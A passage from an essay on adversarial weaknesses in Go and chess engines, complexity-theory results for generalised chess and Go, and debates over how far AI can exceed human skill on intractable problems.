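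In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones. It then needs to take one back but can't, because the recapture would repeat an earlier board position, which the rules of Go forbid. One of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life as a result. KataGo's network receives an input marking the moves this rule forbids, but it still misses a trap two or three moves deep. The attack is much less effective when KataGo searches more.

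### KataGo since the attacks

Wu said in his interview that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, because its developers keep adding examples by hand, but he still calls the underlying problem unsolved. Rings differ in size, in the number and kind of eyes, and in how many empty points each group has left, and several groups can race to capture one another at once. Training covers most of these combinations, but the network still fails in a few.

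*Extra Networks*, a page on KataGo's website, describes work on blind spots as continuing through 2025 and notes that Go networks in general are still weak in positions with very large groups or capturing races. The 56 percent in the table is for a network from May 2024. KataGo's 2026 networks should resist the published attacks better, but every earlier round suggests that an attacker trained against them would still win some games.

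Commentators did not credit Shin's two wins in July 2026 to any such attack. Yangcheng Evening News attributed his win in the second game to calm defence and an accurate endgame.

### Fortresses in chess

A better-known weakness of chess engines is the fortress, in which the side with less material arranges its pieces so that the opponent can never break in. For example, a rook and a few pawns can draw against a queen if they cover every square through which the enemy king could enter. An engine's evaluation still favors the side with the queen because of its extra material, even if the queen cannot achieve anything. The game is drawn after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, but that point often lies beyond the engine's search, and one pawn move restarts the count. A strong player can often see without calculating that there is no way in.

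The final of season 27 of the Top Chess Engine Championship, which ended in January 2025, produced two such endings. My TCEC Experience's *Season 27 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025) reports that Leela beat Stockfish in two early games and held the games with colours reversed with a queen-against-rook fortress. In one of them, Stockfish's evaluation for a while showed a win. Stockfish still won the final, with 35 wins, 47 draws and 18 losses.

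*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a more extreme case from another engine championship. Leela, using a transformer network, built a fortress in a position that looked lost and drew the game. Stockfish evaluated its own advantage at +7 after searching 11 billion positions, and its evaluation stayed above +3 for over 100 moves. A score of +3 normally means a winning chance of over 99 percent.

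Some positions that look like fortresses can be won. In game 84 of the season 27 final, Leela had a rook and a bishop against two rooks, and its evaluation was close to a draw. Stockfish manoeuvred for a very long time, drove the bishop off its diagonal on move 74 and won. In game 94, Stockfish found a win with eight pieces left on the board, but Leela's evaluation still showed a draw and did not begin to change until seven moves later. Tablebases stop at seven pieces, so neither engine could look up the answer. A person judging either position by its appearance might have agreed with Leela.

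A fortress also gains less than the ring in Go, since it gives the weaker side a draw at most. That side has to survive long enough to reach the fortress, and in ordinary chess people lose to Stockfish well before then.

### Errors that newer engines have fixed

*Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) ran later versions of Stockfish on positions from one game of the match that Stockfish 8 lost to AlphaZero. After a serious mistake by Stockfish 8, version 11 evaluated the position as a disadvantage of only 0.25 pawns, and version 14 as one of 1.12. Version 12, the first with a neural network, already clearly identified the mistake. Engines reach middlegame positions like these in almost every game, so developers had a strong reason to improve play there.

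Progress on fortresses is harder to establish. *Diversifying AI* (2023), a study of AlphaZero, used variations on a puzzle by the physicist Roger Penrose in which one side has a huge material advantage but no way through. Stockfish did better when there were few lines to calculate than when the solution depended on recognising a pattern, and a small change to a position could alter how well it did. Stockfish has gained rating points with every release since, but fortresses come up too rarely in test games to affect its rating much.

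Researchers can also find errors without a stronger player to judge them, by comparing evaluations that should be equal. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) did this with Leela and found equivalent positions to which it gave different values. Leela searched only 400 positions per move, so some of these errors would probably disappear under match conditions.

### Rare gaps or missing coverage

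These failures may be rare gaps in play that is otherwise far above human level, in which case the measured room above human skill is as large as before. If so, people who play normally should gain nothing from the gaps, developers should be able to close each one by training on it, and the next one should be harder to find. Alternatively, an engine's lead may extend only to the positions its training covered. Then new failures should keep turning up wherever someone looks outside that range, engines trained separately in the same way should share them, and greater strength in ordinary games should give little protection.

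Results in ordinary games favour the first reading. Shin had a large prize at stake and a month to prepare, and still needed a two-stone handicap. Pelrine's wins came from one trick, and the adversarial program that found it loses to amateurs. Chess results also support this reading, since Stockfish won the season 27 final by 17 points despite the fortresses.

Training against particular attacks stopped those attacks but didn't give KataGo the general idea that a ring of stones can die, which people pick up quickly. Engines from different developers made the same error. KataGo also plays badly in positions that its training games rarely cover, even when nobody is attacking it. Its developers offer a version that plays on boards of up to 50×50, but their standard networks begin to play nonsensically when the sides reach the thirties. The rules are the same at that size, and a professional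 could presumably still play a sensible game. A volunteer trained one of the networks on large boards for months, and it became stronger than the standard ones by many hundreds of rating points on boards in the high twenties. KataGo also gets little practice in solved endgames, where Husna and Müller found that it threw away about one win in eleven.

An engine can also overtake people in these positions after training on them. Problem 120 of the *Igo Hatsuyōron*, a Go collection from the 1700s, is reputed to be the hardest in the world. In 2019, a KataGo network trained specially on it found important moves that people studying the problem had missed.

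The rating gap still holds for ordinary games, which are what it measures, but it can't be extended to every position the rules allow. Repeating the attack on KataGo's 2026 networks with a new adversary would be a better test of how quickly the weaknesses are being fixed than counting them. If the attacker needed about as much computing as KataGo's own training, the weaknesses would be nearly fixed in practice. If it again needed 5 to 25 percent as much, three more years of training would have changed which examples KataGo handles without removing the underlying weakness.

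## What the proofs of intractability say about room above human play

Researchers found KataGo's errors by trial, by attacking it. Complexity theory, which studies how much computation a problem takes as its size grows, can prove that errors exist without finding them. In chess, and in Go under some rules, any program that answers quickly must misjudge some positions once the board is large enough. Several writers on artificial intelligence have taken such results to mean that no machine can be much better than people at hard problems. Others consider chess and Go the clearest evidence against that conclusion.

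### The theorems

Intractability proofs describe how the computation needed to solve a problem grows with its size, so theorists study generalised games, whose boards can be any size. Generalised chess has an n by n board, one king a side, and more of the other pieces as the board grows. The problem is to decide whether White can force a win from a given position. A polynomial-time algorithm takes at most some fixed power of n steps, such as n³, while an exponential-time one may take something like 2ⁿ. For n = 100, n³ is a million and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

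Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that generalised chess, played on an n×n board, is EXPTIME-complete. This means that it can be solved in exponential time and that no other problem solvable in exponential time is essentially harder. Exponential time is enough because each square is empty or holds one of 12 kinds of piece, so the board has at most 13^(n²) arrangements. A program can work backwards from the checkmates through all of them, as programmers do when they build tablebases. To prove that no problem in the class is harder, Fraenkel and Lichtenstein showed how to convert any exponential-time problem into a chess position that White can win exactly when the answer is yes. The conversion takes polynomial time, so a polynomial-time method for chess would solve all of those problems in polynomial time too.

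Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns showed in 1965 that some problems solvable in exponential time cannot be solved in polynomial time. Given the code of any polynomial-time program, an exponential-time program can run it on that code and return the opposite answer. It therefore differs from every polynomial-time program on at least one input, so no polynomial-time program can solve the same problem. Because of this result, the proof that generalised chess is intractable does not depend on an unproved conjecture. By contrast, the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, is intractable only if the conjecture P ≠ NP is true.

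For Go, Lichtenstein and Sipser (1980) proved that the generalised game is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. This is a weaker guarantee than EXPTIME-completeness, because it makes Go intractable only if P ≠ PSPACE, that is, if polynomial memory can solve more problems than polynomial time can. Nearly all theorists believe this, but Hartmanis and Stearns's argument does not prove it. In 1983 J. M. Robson proved that generalised Go is EXPTIME-complete under the Japanese ko rule.

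A ko is a shape in which each player can capture a single stone in turn, and without a rule they could do so for ever. The Japanese rule forbids recapturing at once but allows it after a move elsewhere. Some other rule sets use superko, which forbids any move that recreates an earlier whole-board position. A program then has to know the history of the game as well as the position, and that history can be exponentially long. *Combinatorial games with exponential space complete decision problems* (Robson, 1984) showed that a ban on repetition can put some games in a harder class, where they need exponential memory. Go with superko is PSPACE-hard and no harder than that class, and nobody narrowed the range for at least 25 years after Robson's papers. A well-known textbook by Christos Papadimitriou lists Go as PSPACE-complete, but its proof is for a modified game that cannot last exponentially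 long.

| Game, on boards of any size | Class | Intractable? |
|---|---|---|
| Chess with no limit on length | EXPTIME-complete | Yes |
| Chess with a polynomial limit on length | PSPACE-complete | If P ≠ PSPACE |
| Go, Japanese ko rule | EXPTIME-complete | Yes |
| Go, superko | PSPACE-hard, solvable in exponential space | If P ≠ PSPACE |

### How a position can hold a computation

Lichtenstein and Sipser's proof starts from a game about a logical formula. Two players take turns setting its variables to true or false, one trying to make the formula true and the other false. Deciding who wins is as hard as any problem in PSPACE. The formula game can be translated into generalised geography, in which two players push a token along arrows between points, never visiting a point twice, until one of them has no move. Lichtenstein and Sipser then built this network on a Go board. Corridors between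 walls of stones act as the arrows, a junction gives one player a choice of direction, and whether a group big enough to decide the game lives depends on where play leaves the corridors.

Play goes through each corridor only once, so the number of moves cannot grow much faster than the size of the board. A program can solve any such game with modest memory, because it can explore one line of play at a time and remember only that line. A proof of EXPTIME-hardness therefore needs positions from which play can last exponentially many moves.

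Larry Stockmeyer and Ashok Chandra designed abstract games of this kind in 1979. Each player controls some true-or-false variables and changes one per turn, with the option of changing it back later. A player loses by making a certain formula true. With n variables there are 2ⁿ settings, so a game with 100 variables can pass through about 10³⁰ of them before a player runs out of safe moves. To encode such a game, a board needs a switch that can be flipped any number of times. A ko works in Go because it has two states, depending on who captured last, and flipping it uses up no space. In chess, a piece that can move back and forth between two useful squares serves the same purpose.

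Tournament rules allow too few moves for this, because only captures and pawn moves restart the fifty-move count towards a draw. The 16 pawns can make at most six moves each and there are 30 possible captures, but at least eight captures must also be pawn moves for the pawns to get past one another. That leaves 118 restarts, so a game lasts at most about 5,900 moves if a player always claims the draw. On larger boards, the number of restarts grows only polynomially, so the maximum game length does too if the limit stays at fifty. James Storer proved in 1983 that chess with a polynomial limit on its length is PSPACE-complete. The unconditional theorem therefore applies to a version of chess that nobody plays, and the version closer to real chess is intractable only if P ≠ PSPACE.

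### What the proofs leave out

None of the theorems applies to a board of one fixed size. Chess on 64 squares has at most 2 × 13⁶⁴, or about 4 × 10⁷¹, positions, counting whose turn it is. A table listing the right move for each would play perfectly in a fixed time, so complexity theory counts ordinary chess as an easy problem, even though the Earth has only about 10⁵⁰ atoms to build the table from. The lower bound takes effect only above some board size, which depends on how much space it takes to encode a hard problem as a chess position. If each bit of the problem took 100 columns, an 8×8 board could not hold even one bit.

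A large number of positions does not prove that a game is difficult either. Fraenkel gave the example of nim, in which players take turns removing any number of objects from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last object wins. With 72 heaps of up to nine objects, nim has 10⁷² positions, more than the bound for chess, but anyone can learn to play it perfectly. The method is to write the heap sizes in binary, one under another, and leave an even number of ones in every column. Heaps of 3, 4 and 5 are 011, 100 and 101, and only the middle column is odd. Taking two objects from the heap of 3 is a winning move, because it leaves 001, 100 and 101, with every column even. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein's theorem rules out a shortcut like this that works for chess on boards of every size. It does not rule out one for the 8×8 board alone, though nobody has found one.

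Proofs of hardness also concern the worst positions, which players may never meet. Wolfe proved in *Go Endgames Are PSPACE-Hard* that Go can be hard even when safe stones divide the board into separate, simple areas, because combining the areas is difficult. Yet the exact solver that Husna and Müller used against KataGo finds perfect moves in such positions on a 19×19 board, because the board has room for only a modest number of open areas. Wolfe also mentions a proof by Marcel Crâşmaru and John Tromp that ladders, chases in which one side threatens a capture with every move, are PSPACE-complete. Theorists constructed the hard ladders to be hard, and beginners learn to read ordinary ones by running a finger along a diagonal.

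A lower bound on the computation needed for perfect play is not a lower bound on the computation needed to beat a person, since people don't play perfectly. *10 quick takes about AGI* concludes that complexity theory has nothing practical to offer about the limits of AI or human ability, because its results mostly concern exact, fully general methods as problems grow without limit. That goes a little too far. Complexity classes are a fair guide to which problems are easy, and they help explain why computers can sort enormous lists but struggle to simulate large molecules exactly. But they compare problems with one another, while measuring the room above human play requires comparing two players of the same game. A theorem that both players must err on some positions doesn't tell us which of them errs more often.

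### From hardness to small gains

The sceptical argument about AI can be set out in four steps:

1. Most tasks that matter, from scheduling to designing better computers, are intractable to solve exactly.
2. On an intractable task, every agent has to rely on heuristics, which are methods that usually give good answers.
3. People have refined their heuristics over generations and already use most of the good ones.
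4. A more intelligent agent would therefore do only a little better than people.

The writer Ramez Naam has argued along these lines, using protein folding and chemical simulation as examples. He reasons that if the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only √2 (about 1.4) times as intelligent as the team, or about 70 percent as intelligent as itself. Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief technology officer, argued that some mathematical problems are provably so hard that people who work on them need not fear for their jobs.

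In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) argues against this position, which he calls the "intelligence fizzle". On this view, an AI that does an amount of work w to improve itself gains only the logarithm of w, and reinvesting the gain adds almost nothing. Millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would then achieve only logarithmically more than one copy. Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, knew of nobody who had defended the view seriously and at length, though he acknowledged that people who expect nothing to happen seldom write papers about it.

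Chess and Go fit the four steps as well as any task does, except for the conclusion. Their generalised forms are computationally hard, players can rely only on heuristics, and generations of professionals have refined those heuristics for money and fame. Yet engines lead the best human chess player by between 400 and 1,200 rating points, and the best human Go player needed two handicap stones to compete with KataGo.

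Gwern points out in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that Myhrvold cites chess and Go as AI's most impressive successes in the same passage where he presents computational hardness as protection for human mathematicians. The mistake is to infer that because everybody must use heuristics, everybody's heuristics are about equally good. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Gwern quotes, says that to defeat humanity, robots would only need "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics that we picked up" from evolution.

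The games also weaken the claim that human heuristics were already good. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, stresses that AlphaGo Zero discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and got better as a result. It also predicted human experts' moves less accurately than the first AlphaGo, at about 51 percent against 55 percent. If human play had been close to the best possible, a stronger program should have agreed with experts more often.

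A proof that a task is intractable does not show how much room is left above the best current methods. The travelling salesman problem is NP-hard, yet by 2007 researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474 percent longer than the shortest possible one. A perfect solver could have shortened that tour by at most about one kilometre in 2,100. Other intractable problems can leave much more room, and this one example does not show how much they usually leave.

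### Does a single board count?

Chess on 64 squares is not intractable in the technical sense because it is a single finite case, but so are a factory's schedule for next week and a protein of known length. A sceptic therefore can't dismiss success at chess on that ground and still apply the intractability proofs to such practical problems. If the theorems don't apply to fixed sizes, the sceptical argument fails regardless of the evidence from games. If they are a rough guide to what is hard in practice, chess and Go are fair tests.

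A better version of the objection is that engines might lose their lead as boards grow. KataGo's standard networks do break down on very large boards, though extra training partly fixes this. Matches between professionals and retrained networks on boards of 19, 25, 31 and 37 lines would show whether the lead shrinks with size when both sides have had time to adapt. These matches would not measure the exponent that theorists care about, but the sceptic's claim is about practical tasks, and a trend over four sizes would be direct evidence for or against it.

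### Small edges and large prizes

Tiny differences in move quality add up to wins over a game. Sukwoong Choi and colleagues, in a result that Gwern cites, found that professional Go players lose about 1.2 percentage points of winning probability with each move. At that rate, a player in an even position would lose all 50 points in about 42 moves against an opponent who lost none. The whole rating gap is therefore compatible with the sceptic's conclusion that the engine's moves are at most slightly better than the human ones.

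Gwern answers that the real world is full of contests of the same kind. A horse wins by a fraction of a second, and a shipping company that removes the last 1 or 2 percent of waste from its routes can beat rivals whose profit margins are no wider than that. Advantages also accumulate. By the rating formula, the engine Komodo of 2016 would have scored about 94 percent in each game against Carlsen at his peak, which Gwern converts into a 99.8 percent chance of winning a five-game match. (The conversion ignores draws.)

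How much small improvements add up to depends on the payoff, though. An investor who earns 8 percent a year has 59 percent more after fifty years than one who earns 7 percent, which is a large advantage but not a decisive one. A delivery firm with the perfect tour would gain almost nothing from it unless its competitors were close to bankruptcy. So the objection does limit what games can show. They show that small improvements over human judgement are possible on hard problems, and that these improvements decide the result in a winner-takes-all contest. Whether they matter as much elsewhere has to be judged task by task.

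Some edges in chess are substantial. An engine that can start a slow game a knight down against a grandmaster and still compete on even terms is exploiting errors worth about three pawns. Vasik Rajlich, who wrote Rybka, checked grandmasters' play with his program and found it full of mistakes. "I am surprised how far they are from perfection," he said.

### Computing power

Engines examine far more positions than people do, so perhaps they show only that enormous computing power can produce a modest gain. Yudkowsky puts Kasparov at about two moves a second and Deep Blue at two billion. The usual figure for Deep Blue is 200 million positions a second, which is still a hundred million times Kasparov's rate.

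The ratio has fallen a long way since then. At three minutes a move, Kasparov would have looked at around 360 positions. Stockfish 8 reached a rating of 2800 on an engine list with 68,000 positions a move, about 190 times as many. Leela needed fewer positions a move than Stockfish 8 in its classical knight-odds games.

Comparing the number of positions examined also makes humans look more efficient than they are. Yudkowsky uses a crude estimate of 10¹⁶ operations a second for the brain and notes that Rybka was far stronger than Kasparov on 2.8 billion. By that count, Kasparov had over three million times the computing power but played worse. Yudkowsky attributes this to evolution, which never selected people for chess, so they play it with visual systems that evolved to spot tigers. Most of a brain cannot be used for chess, so comparing total operations is not quite fair either. The engine's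 total should also include the computation used in training, which is large for a modern network.

Adding more people does not seem to help much. In 1999 Kasparov played one game over the internet against a team of more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move with advice from four young chess stars. A typical move received about 5,000 votes, and Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves. According to Yudkowsky, the team played far above the level of its individual members but could not copy one member's skill into the others, as programs can. Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's discussions, and he concedes that this weakens the example a good deal.

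Even if the engines' lead did come from computing, the fizzle would still require logarithmic returns. Over a wide range, each doubling of thinking time adds a roughly constant number of chess rating points, which looks like logarithmic returns, but a rating is itself a logarithm. Measured by the ratio of expected scores, Fruit's strength grew in proportion to its thinking time, while Stockfish 14's grew much more slowly. Whether returns look poor depends on the unit and on how strong the player already is, not on a complexity class.

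### Exact rules and free practice

Most real problems lack features that made chess and Go easy for machines to learn. Mind Matters (2021) quotes the computer scientist Pedro Domingos calling games "a very, very unusual thing". In chess and Go the players see everything, and nobody disputes the result. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"*, Barak and Edelman add that a game offers few legal moves at a time and that a program can return to a position repeatedly to try different moves. A program learning by trial and error in the world has neither advantage. If each step has a 1 percent chance of leading to a dead end, a plan of 100 steps succeeds 37 percent of the time and a plan of 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts. A program attempting the longer plan would almost never reach a reward to learn from.

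Yudkowsky grants that Go is a closed system that a program can practise alone, but he replies that people had the same closed system and took centuries to learn what AlphaGo Zero surpassed in three days. A critic who relies on the difference between Go and the wider world has to claim both that the world holds facts that even a fast thinker would learn very slowly, and that programs could not acquire the facts people have already gathered. Yudkowsky was arguing with the economist Robin Hanson, who expects progress in AI to come from many small improvements spread over many firms. Hanson answered that one capable system built around one simple method is little evidence either way about systems with broad abilities.

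The reply about centuries is a good one about speed, but it does not show that a program could have learned without the perfect simulator. KataGo's trouble with rings of stones came from a gap in its practice, and a program trained on simulations of the world would keep meeting unfamiliar cases of that sort in the world itself.

Barak and Edelman also argue that superior intelligence helps less and less as plans reach further into an unpredictable future. They accept that AI will surpass people in engineering, hacking and much of science, where others can judge work soon after it is done, but they expect much less from it in long-term strategy, such as running a company or a country. Weather forecasting has a similar limit. A sophisticated model beats a simple one by a wide margin over a few days, but further ahead neither does better than the seasonal average.

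Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information were the key to leadership, boards would choose leaders from the top 0.1 percent of ability. They cite the scores of Swedish men on army entrance tests. Chief executives of companies with 250 or more employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average and doctors about 1.2, although the executives earned three times as much. These scores are weak evidence because they reflect whom boards appoint and give little indication of how a much more intelligent person would do in the post. Scores did rise with company size, since executives of the smallest companies scored 0.4 and those of mid-sized ones 0.6.

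A partial reply is that chess engines do not foresee the end of a game either. They recalculate after each of the opponent's moves, and their advantage still grows over sixty moves. An agent that revises its plan whenever something unexpected happens needs to judge its current position well more than it needs a long forecast. Barak and Edelman could answer that judging a chess position is far easier than judging a company's, and the games provide no evidence against that. A reader of their essay raised a different objection, that an AI needs only one long-term plan that works, so a proof that it has no advantage would have to cover all such plans.

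Barak and Edelman think the relevant contest is between an AI with long-term goals and people who have AI tools of their own. Something similar happened in chess during the 1990s and 2000s, when teams of a person and an engine regularly beat engines playing alone. Gwern wrote that by 2018 the person no longer added anything. Players with an engine are now safe from other engines if they follow its advice, so the tools protect people but leave them no decisions to make. The partnership would look quite different in fields where human judgement still improves on the tool's.

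Some recent essays pass over these distinctions. Persuasion's *Our Deep Blue Moment* treats Kasparov's defeat as a model for what is now happening to everyone, not only to a few dozen grandmasters. Stafford's *Superhuman intelligence already exists* compares engine ratings above 3600 with Carlsen's record of 2882, although the two come from separate pools, and says that for an ordinary person, facing such a program is "like playing chess with God". That comparison is fair enough for an ordinary person, who would find it hard to tell a strong engine from a perfect player. But engines are still some way from perfect play, since the newest version of Stockfish regularly beats the one before it.

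### Gains that flatten

Top chess engines now gain little from more time, and they draw nearly every game from the normal starting position. This evidence suggests the sceptic was right that returns diminish and wrong only about where. The location matters for Yudkowsky's argument that nobody had given a reason why the difficulty of building better minds should rise sharply just above the human level, which would be an odd coincidence. There was no such rise in chess. Stockfish 8 gained about 500 points from eight doublings of its search above the 2800 mark, and returns became very small only towards the end.

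In chess, where the flattening of the rating curve is easiest to see, the best humans are still several hundred points below the level where it begins. A draw with perfect play also limits how high chess ratings can go, and most work has no similar limit. Go lacks this margin for draws, so a program that is better by a fraction of a point per game can keep winning more often. Go would therefore be a better test of whether gains on hard problems run out soon after the human level, with KataGo playing copies of itself that have twice the thinking time and komi set as close to fair as possible.
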